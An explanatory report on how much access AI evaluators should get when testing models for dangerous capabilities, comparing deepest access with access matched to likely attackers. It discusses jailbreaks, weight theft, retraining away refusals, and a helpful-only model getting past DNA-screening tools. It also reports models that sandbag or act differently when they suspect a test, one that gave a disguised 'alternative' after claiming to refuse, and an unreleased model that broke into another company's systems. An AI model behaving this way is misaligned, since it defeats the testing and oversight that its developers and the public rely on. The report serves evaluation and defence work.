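# Matching an AI evaluator's access to the access an attacker would have

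## What access to a model means, and why it changes a test's result

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these evaluations, and this report covers those that test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by guiding work on a dangerous virus or by breaking into computer networks. A company may use the result to decide whether to release the model, who can use it, and how much protection to build around it. Some evaluations consist of a few hundred questions, marked like a school exam. In others, evaluators give the model a computer and a task, and score what it produces.

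A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is close to what its developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, so many leading companies keep theirs on their own servers, and customers send in text and read the reply. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

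Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data, and developers use it to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. These learned refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure for withholding dangerous help from users. Other safeguards include monitoring, account bans, and filters that scan what users type and what the model returns. Refusals are stored in the weights, so someone who copied the weights would get the refusals too, but not the filters, monitoring or bans, which run on the company's servers.

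For testing, a developer can produce a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, though this may take some work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model for several goals at once, including refusal. In that case no earlier version without refusals exists, and the company has to make one.

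Even a model with no safeguards will perform poorly if the tester prompts it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through better prompting, tools such as a search engine, or further training. Testers can't be sure they have found the best way to ask, so a score is evidence that the model can do at least that much, but doesn't show how much more it could do.

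### Three depths of access

How far testers can take elicitation depends on what access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes this access in terms taken from security and software testing, and most later writing on AI evaluation uses the same terms.

| Depth | What the tester has | What the tester can do with it |
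|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Sends inputs and reads outputs, with no view of the internals | Put test questions to the model; try other wordings and tools |
| Grey-box access | Black-box access plus some internal signals or controls | See how probable the model rated each possible next word, which gives a steadier estimate from fewer runs; fine-tune through the developer's interface |
| White-box access | Full access to the internals, weights included | Retrain the model freely; look inside it for knowledge that its answers do not show |

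The line between grey-box and white-box access is a matter of convention. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and reserves the white-box label for testers who can also rewrite the rule training uses to adjust the weights. The grey-box label fits better here because some companies sell fine-tuning to their customers, so people outside the company can have it too.

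A more serious problem is that describing a test by its depth of access leaves out whether the safeguards were on. Charnock and colleagues correctly count queries to a helpful-only model, and queries with the filters switched off, as black-box access, because the tester still only sends and reads text. But a member of the public typing into a chat window also has black-box access, and tests with these two kinds of access can produce very different results.

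### What a low score can mean

A model may score close to zero on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but declined to answer.

Two results from 2026 show how much these cases can differ. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version that OpenAI meant to launch still refused outright, because its refusals came from training. The helpful-only version set SecureBio's highest recorded score on the task. It reliably got past one commercial screening tool, though by a known method that would be inconvenient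 in practice.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the opposite case. Its Claude Opus 5 refused to run a harmful influence campaign, and the helpful-only version of the same model was well below the ability needed to run one on its own. Both released models refused, even though the first model's underlying performance was the best on record.

Safeguards can also hide improvements from one model to the next. On most of its tests of hacking skill, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than its predecessor when both ran without safeguards, and about equal when both ran with them.

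Leaving refused questions out of a model's score only partly corrects for refusals. SecureBio (2026) used this method when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. On a set of questions about laboratory work with especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. An older model, Claude Opus 4, refused over 90% of the set but did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Opus 4 scores less than 10% and looks harmless if refusals count as wrong answers, but it looks stronger than GPT-5.5 if they are left out. Neither figure is a good measure of Opus 4, because the few questions it answered are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

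A model can say it refuses a request and still help with it. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 began every run by saying it refused, but in many of those runs it then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request.

A better approach is to measure ability and willingness separately. Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They estimated ability with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer, and willingness with 39 open-ended versions that a separate filter had rated unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed about the same ability, answering 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. All four models are long out of date, and 39 questions is a small sample. The design is still useful because it distinguishes two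 models that would have scored about the same on a test of knowledge alone.

A tester who records only refusals cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with good safeguards, and that difference matters as soon as someone gets past the safeguards. If the tester records only ability, they cannot tell whether a dangerous model has good or poor safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would consider offering a dangerous but well-guarded model through the company's own interface, without releasing the weights, but they would not release a poorly guarded one at all.

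### Deepest access or matched access

The person who commissions a test has to choose how much access to give the evaluator. One policy is to give the evaluator every form of access available, whoever the attacker may be. The other, matched access, is to give the evaluator the same access a specified attacker would have, such as an ordinary paid account.

The case for giving testers the deepest access is that a negative result is then strong evidence about attackers with less access. If a capable team cannot get useful help from a helpful-only model, even when free to retrain it, a stranger using a chat window is very unlikely to get any. A negative result with the safeguards on goes out of date much sooner. Bowen and colleagues treat such a result as only a lower bound on the harm, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Weights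 can also leak, and a company cannot recall them. Deeper access also makes up for some of the disadvantage a small team with a few days to test has against many attackers with no deadline.

The case for matched access is that harm depends on what attackers can obtain. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Testing such a model with all its safeguards off will often reveal dangerous knowledge, but the result will be the same whether the safeguards are excellent or missing. A company deciding whether to open a chat service to the public needs to know how good its safeguards are. Charnock and colleagues note that deep access also creates risks, because an evaluator learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model directly. They think companies can contain both dangers.

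Matching the attacker's access and testing with the deepest access give the evaluator the same access when the attacker holds the weights. For other attackers, the choice between the two policies depends largely on how far one trusts the evaluator's list of likely attackers. If the evaluator assumes that nobody will find a jailbreak and somebody does, the matched test no longer describes the real situation, and nothing in its result will show this. But a test on the bare weights skips the filters, so it provides no evidence about whether they work.

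### How computer security handles the same choice

Security specialists have been debating how much access to give testers for much longer than AI researchers have. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break into its own systems. It may give them only what an outsider could find, an ordinary user's account, or the source code and network plans. Testers call these arrangements black-box, grey-box and white-box, the same names used in AI testing. Black-box testing is the most realistic, but it is wasteful because testers spend paid days discovering what a patient intruder could learn over months. Giving them the code and plans lets them cover far more ground in the same time, at some loss of realism. Many organisations buy both kinds of test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites penetration testing as evidence that companies can share sensitive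 information with outsiders under controlled terms.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote on military ciphers, held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Security engineers now apply this principle widely, and it carries over to AI safeguards, so a filter that works only while attackers do not know what it looks for is weak. But Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy did not have the key, and a customer who has read everything about a company's filters can still only type prompts. The principle is therefore a good reason to tell testers how the safeguards work but a much weaker reason to give them the weights, though people sometimes extend it that far. Charnock and colleagues distinguish model information from model access. Casper and colleagues have a separate name, "outside-the-box" access, for access to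 documents, training data and internal test results.

In adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make AI systems fail, anyone who claims that a defence works should state the threat model, meaning what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, the claim "this image classifier is robust" cannot be checked until it specifies an attacker, such as one who holds the classifier's weights and may alter each pixel slightly. The attacker need not be the strongest imaginable. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers studied black-box attacks on image systems mainly because real attackers do not always have white-box access.

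### The case against black-box audits

Much of the present debate about access to AI models starts from Casper and colleagues, who argued that black-box audits miss too much. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had been given only black-box access and some documents. A language model has too many possible inputs to cover, so testers try the ones that occur to them and can miss failures they didn't think to look for. With black-box access, testers also cannot see the system's separate parts, so they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Most importantly, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none.

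In the clearest example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model shifts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of user. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence against flattery than any number of transcripts. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet made thorough analysis work at the scale of large models.

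Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box audits find more problems even when the public will only have black-box access to the system. The evidence for this is uneven. White-box attacks are clearly stronger against image systems, but for language models the paper lists black-box methods, including prompts written by people, among the most effective. Their better argument is that the methods find different failures, and that attacks developed on open models have succeeded against closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. An attacker without the target's weights may therefore do better than the phrase "black-box access" suggests. The paper is a survey and does not estimate how much each deeper level of access improves an audit.

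Practice has changed slowly since then. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and products. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Casper and colleagues concluded that an audit must state what access the auditors had before anyone can interpret it, and that more access allows more scrutiny. Both conclusions seem right to me, but neither settles which attacker a given result describes, partly because their subject is wider than misuse. An auditor who looks for racial bias or copyrighted training data has no attacker in mind, so more access is simply better. For misuse, the meaning of a result depends on the access an attacker would have. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in every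 chat session but helps with it after a little retraining. A white-box audit will find that help. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or if a thief takes them, that finding describes the danger directly. If the developer sells only a chat service and keeps the weights secure, the finding shows that a great deal depends on the safeguards, which somebody still has to test with a customer's access.

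## Decide which claim the test must support

The person who commissions a test should write down the claim they want it to support before anyone chooses the evaluator's access. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. Let X stand for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a hospital's network without expert help. People usually want to know one of four things about X, and each needs a different test.

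| Claim | Access the test needs | What could make the claim wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Any access; one genuine success is enough | Very little, though a success in a test may not carry over to real conditions |
| No likely attacker could get X from the model | At least the access and skill of the best likely attacker, and preferably more | Better techniques, new attackers, stolen weights |
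| The deployed service keeps X from its users | A customer's account, with every safeguard running | A new jailbreak, or a change to the safeguards |
| The weights need protection of a given strength | A helpful-only model that testers can retrain freely, as a thief could | Better ways of retraining |

An evaluator can easily test one of these claims and report another. For instance, they might spend a week failing to get harmful output through a chat interface and treat that as evidence that the model would be harmless if its weights were stolen.

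### Showing that a model can do X

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a model's success on a dangerous task as a lower bound on its ability. Deeper access makes such a success easier to find but doesn't make it stronger proof. The paper also warns against reading too much into a score. A model that gets 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions right will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but its score may not carry over to real attacks, which aren't drawn from that set.

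A tester's help can also make a success misleading. If an expert corrects the model at every step, the test shows what the expert and the model can do together. Fine-tuning causes a similar problem, because training a model on the exact task may teach it a skill it did not have. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Josh Clymer suspects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully only when a certain date appears in its prompt. A success after such training still matters if attackers could get the same training data, so the evaluator should report what the training contained.

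Failures are much harder to interpret. In a test that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The success rate rose to 71% with one attempt per flaw and 100% with several. The first result therefore reflected the testers' methods as much as the model. GPT-4 Turbo is old, but tests of newer models can have the same problem.

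Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, but they make an important exception for misuse. If the worry is a human attacker, evaluators only need to consider what humans can get out of the model, not abilities that nobody can reach. "No likely attacker could get X" is therefore a weaker claim than "the model cannot do X", and a test might be able to support it.

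### Standing in for the attackers

To support a claim about what attackers cannot do, an evaluator needs a good substitute for the attackers. In Clymer's approach, the developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can on that task, and uses the result to estimate how much harm could follow in real use.

He also separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by prompting the model, retraining it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerous the model itself might become in real use, when it meets situations that testing did not cover. The two are easy to confuse because they use much the same techniques.

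Both purposes require what Clymer calls a bounding adversary, a stand-in at least as dangerous as the adversary it replaces. A test team can stand in for human attackers. To stand in for an untrusted model, the developer builds a version that behaves as badly as the original plausibly might.

Clymer's example of a human stand-in is a team of 100 full-time contractors. He argues that they outnumber the probable pool of lone terrorists and that each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors have the same access as the terrorists or better and still cannot get X, the terrorists probably can't either. Judging the test then means comparing the two groups' labour and skill.

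A test team that only matches the attackers in number and skill is too small to show that all of them would fail. Suppose 100 contractors try independently and all fail. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test cannot comfortably rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, if 10 equally skilled attackers make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, and with 100 attackers it is about 95%. Real contractors should do better than this suggests because they are more skilled and can share what they learn, but attackers may also have years to keep trying.

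Clymer's comparison also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, but people keep publishing better ways to fine-tune models and build tools around them. The contractors can read this research as easily as a terrorist can, so they should keep pace with lone attackers as long as the developer keeps paying them to test. They cannot keep pace with everyone who works on open models, because that community has more labour and ideas than a hundred contractors and will invent techniques they can't test with today. Clymer thinks a developer probably cannot produce a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community.

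His answer is to forecast improvements and repeat the tests as methods get better. This works for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, repeating the tests only lets the developer learn what other people can already do.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's stricter condition, a misuse test works only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses and find every route an attacker could exploit. They thought this was possible in principle but that the evaluations of 2024 did not achieve it. Access that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, can give evaluators an advantage, but only until attackers get it too. If the weights leak, attackers are "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators".

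A claim that no likely attacker could get X therefore depends on the weights being secure. The evaluator should put this condition in writing. "As of March, no lone attacker could get X, provided that nobody steals the weights" can be checked and later withdrawn. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts thought determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

Even without theft, states complicate the comparison. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not match a national weapons or intelligence programme, and secrecy makes it hard to judge how far behind they are. Barnett and Thiergart argued that a state with its own experts may find it easier to do X directly than to get it from a model that isn't much better than people, but that this stops being true once models exceed human ability or make attacks much cheaper. Models may have reached that point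 in hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Claims about the service and the weights

To support the claim that a service keeps X from its users, a test has to run on the service. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide how much protection a model needs, lists three ways that safeguards might stop a malicious user: the model and its safeguards may hold up against jailbreaks, monitoring may catch the user before the harm becomes serious, or the company may give access only to people it trusts.

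Claims about a company's refusals and filters, its monitoring, and its choice of who gets access need different tests. A tester with an ordinary account can try to get past the refusals and filters. Testing the monitoring takes longer, and if the company exempts the testers' accounts from its bans, the test won't show whether the bans stop an attacker. Prompting can't test whether the company gives access to the right people, so somebody has to examine how it checks applicants.

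A test of the service also needs a result from the helpful-only model for comparison. If the helpful-only model completes 80 of 100 dangerous tasks and the service completes 2, the safeguards are blocking a great deal. If the helpful-only model completes only 3, the test gives almost no evidence about the safeguards because there was little for them to block, and a later model with the same safeguards could be dangerous.

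The claim about the weights concerns someone who has already stolen them, so the test should give the evaluator what the thief would have. Such a test measures how much harm a theft could do, while security specialists have to assess separately how difficult the theft would be. A claim of "protection of a given strength" is vague until the company names the thieves it expects to stop. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic amended one of the security standards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control (Anthropic, 2026). A capability test can show whether such an exclusion is reasonable by measuring how much those people would gain from the weights.

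### What companies and the EU require of testers

OpenAI's written policy comes close to matched access. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, calls for tests that approximate the full capability the assumed adversary could extract from the model. Under the framework, testers should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Testing should also be "tailored depending on the level of expected access", for example by including fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Offering fine-tuning to customers or publishing the weights can also require a new assessment under the framework.

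This is a mixture of the two policies. The assumed attacker determines how much retraining the testers do, but the testers always work with refusals almost entirely removed, as if every attacker had a jailbreak, which is a sensible precaution. The rule is weaker on theft. If OpenAI does not plan to release the weights, the expected access does not include retraining them, but a thief could retrain them anyway. Read literally, the rule asks for a test that supports a claim about customers but gives little support to the claim about thieves.

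OpenAI announced on 18 August that it will replace this document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI, most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published text in early December 2026, so its wording on expected access still stands. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest level. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI said it was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk.

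OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also addresses the uncertainty of negative results by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out. This leads to unnecessary precautions if the model is harmless, but the company doesn't have to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability before it acts.

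Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to requiring the deepest access. Versions 2.0 to 2.2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and to test models without safety training that might hide their abilities. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting. The attacker's resources still mattered, but the company's plan to keep the weights private did not justify skipping retraining.

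Such a rule proved hard to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

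Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes roadmaps of safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the risk across all its deployed models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside review of these reports. An estimate of total risk has to combine what the model can do, who might use it and how well the safeguards work. It is more informative than a pass or fail on a test, but readers have to check each report to see which attackers Anthropic assumed. The change came as negative claims were getting harder to defend. Earlier in February, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

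In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the results would also cover the systems others were likely to build with them. Its original framework, like Anthropic's, relied on a safety buffer, meaning that warning signs should appear in tests well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order, because better elicitation could reveal both at once.

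The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, states the matching requirement most clearly. Appendix 3.2 requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario, and must also match the way they expect people to use the model, including its tools. The Code's definition of "model" covers versions with few or no mitigations, so a company cannot satisfy the requirement by testing only the version that refuses.

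The Code's rule is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it makes the attacker's ability a minimum. Matching the attacker exactly is enough, but an evaluator who goes further has a margin for techniques they didn't think of. The rule still has the usual weakness of matched access, since the test will leave out a thief if the company's list of attackers does.

### When the model is the actor to fear

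Matching assumes that the danger comes from a person with some particular access to the model. If the worry is instead that the model will do harm without anyone asking it to, there is no attacker whose access an evaluator could copy. The evaluator also can't limit the test to abilities that the most capable human attacker could draw out, as they could when testing for misuse, because the model may have abilities that no person knows how to draw out and could use them without a person's help.

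In July 2026, according to Constantin, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody outside OpenAI had an account that could reach the model, so a test based on customers' access would have missed the danger.

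Clymer's second kind of elicitation applies here. A model might do badly on a test for several reasons, and he thinks some are easier to fix than others. Even after helpful-only training, a model may still be reluctant to do harmful things. Adding some dangerous tasks to the training will probably remove that reluctance, because the reluctance should appear across many tasks. Sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, is harder to fix because a model could limit it to the few tests that matter most.

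Further training on dangerous tasks may not stop a model from holding back on a test. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks is secretly cooperating with other AI systems and the model does poorly on it, the developer still can't conclude that the model lacks the ability. The model may be holding back on that task alone, and none of the training tasks would have exposed this.

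Training also needs a standard of good performance. A person can show a model how to do a task, but the model's own best method may be different. Clymer mentions that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to copy people could leave it weaker than if it used its own method. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there are no examples to train on for abilities beyond any human's.

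Clymer did not think the models of his day could sandbag on selected tasks. If they couldn't, prompting a helpful-only model would be an adequate test. That reassurance is now weak. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators much deeper access when the risk is loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, reports that several leading models have written in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

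Apollo tested whether awareness of a test changes behaviour by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that such awareness can change behaviour, at least in o3. A tester with black-box access could not have run either experiment.

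A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which signs of test awareness appeared in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time and only in its internal activity 6.5% of the time. The second figure depends on tools that interpret internal activity, and there is no independent record of what the model recognised to check them against. It is also Anthropic's measurement of its own model, which is part of Apollo's argument for letting outsiders make such measurements.

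Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, permission to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and the relevant tools. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of tests by altering its internal activity, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it argues that outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own testers unless the company can show that this is unnecessary.

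Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it does this kind of testing for AI companies. Its argument is still convincing for loss of control, because the relevant comparison is with the model, which always has full use of its own abilities. The argument does not apply to every misuse test. An evaluator can find out whether a customer can get X from a chat service without reading the model's internal activity. Reading it would help if the evaluator suspected that the model was holding back, but most of the work would still be trying what a customer would try.

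OpenAI has since moved partway towards what Apollo argued for in May. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an arrangement announced in November 2026 that lets Apollo and three other groups work inside the company. OpenAI says each group's access depends on what its evaluation needs, and can include saved copies of models, source code and training data. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did. These are separate claims, and evidence that the safeguards would detect such behaviour would not show that the models are incapable of it.

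## List the threat actors and what each can do to the model

Once the claim is in writing, the evaluator can ask who might prove it wrong. Security specialists call this threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes it in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) as systematically working out how different threat actors might use a frontier model to cause harm. A threat actor is a person or group, described by skill, money, time and access. "Terrorists" is too vague a category to help choose a test, because one terrorist may have a chat account and another a stolen copy of the weights. The table therefore sorts actors by what they can do to the model.

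| Actor | What they can do to the model | What still constrains them | Test access that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Send prompts and connect the model to their own tools | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans, their own skill | An ordinary account on the live service, with every safeguard on (black-box) |
| Approved customer | The same, with looser safeguards in an approved field | Identity checks, the remaining refusals and filters, monitoring | An account with exactly the settings that the company grants (black-box) |
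| Fine-tuning customer | Retrain the model on their own data through the developer's interface | The developer's checks on the data and the finished model, monitoring, cost | Fine-tuning through the same interface, under the same checks (grey-box) |
| Insider | Use unreleased models and internal tools; some staff can also run or alter the weights | Internal permissions, logging, colleagues, fear of prosecution | The strongest internal version with internal tools; for staff who work on the weights, free retraining on the company's machines |
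| Thief of the weights | Run and retrain a copy out of the developer's sight | Computing power, skill, the need for secrecy | A helpful-only model that testers can retrain freely (white-box) |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | The same as the thief, but openly and with other people's help | Computing power and skill | White-box access, plus the best tools and modified versions that the public has produced |

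The insider's access is the hardest to match. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a level between grey-box and white-box, called "de facto white-box", in which a tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. A researcher whose employer lets them work on a model but blocks them from copying it has similar access.

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. According to RAND (2024), the thief must have computing power and know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). It cited Stanford University's 2024 AI Index report for a figure of $78 million to train GPT-4. Prices and model sizes have changed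 since 2024, but running a model still costs a tiny fraction of what training one does.

An actor's access is separate from their skill or backing. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes operations linked to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen that Anthropic had shut down. They included cyberattacks, state surveillance and biological research. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and lists Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as the models involved, all of which Anthropic sells to the public. A group working for a government may therefore have no more access than any other customer, and the test for that group should give a very capable tester a customer's account.

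### One model, several sets of safeguards

An ordinary user and an approved customer may be using the same model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The next day, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could get Mythos 5.1.

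Anthropic loosens the safeguards separately for each field. At launch it relaxed the biological safeguards for members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, and it planned to relax safeguards for security specialists "in the near future" through a separate Cyber Verification Program. An evaluator who has tested an approved biologist's account still knows little about what an approved security specialist could do.

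The gap between the two products is large. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, 50 groups of crashes from the Firefox browser and asked it to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, intervened in every cyber capability test. When they intervene, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the request on most interfaces. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, but this is true only for people who cannot get past the classifiers.

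Some customers have only indirect access to Mythos 5.1. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1, and every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it. To match these customers' access, an evaluator would test Claude Security itself, since the product determines what they can ask for.

The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another. The second description probably refers to filters, because Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version to test influence campaigns. Results from Mythos 5.1 are therefore good evidence of what approved customers can do, but they may understate what a thief could do after removing the remaining refusals.

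OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for cyber work. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said it would use a programme called Daybreak to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions Daybreak among projects that use AI to find and repair software flaws. To match a Daybreak customer's access, an evaluator would have to learn from OpenAI which safeguards it relaxes for that customer and how it checks who is using the account, because testing the public version of Astra would reveal neither.

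### Grading the attackers

Two actors with the same access can achieve very different things with it. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, grades attackers by the size of the operation they can mount. Its five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, are now the usual reference in discussions of AI security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, uses the same definitions.

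| Level | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists |
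| OC3, insiders | Usually one person with far fewer resources | Much smaller | Access to sensitive parts of the organisation | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

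RAND puts insiders and criminal groups together because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defences only partly overlap. This makes sense for planning security, but an evaluator choosing a test should list them separately. A criminal group has to break in before it can do anything to the model, while a senior researcher may already be able to retrain it.

The levels also measure only how well an attacker can break into an organisation. Ten experienced hackers would be at OC3 for stealing weights but might be complete beginners at growing a virus, so the evaluator also needs to grade each actor's skill in the harm itself. In CSIS's ladder analogy, every actor already has some rungs, such as expertise, equipment, money or materials. A model adds some of the missing rungs, and the danger depends on how many are still missing afterwards. A model that explains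 uranium enrichment gives little help to a novice, who has no centrifuges, but could help a state that already has a nuclear industry.

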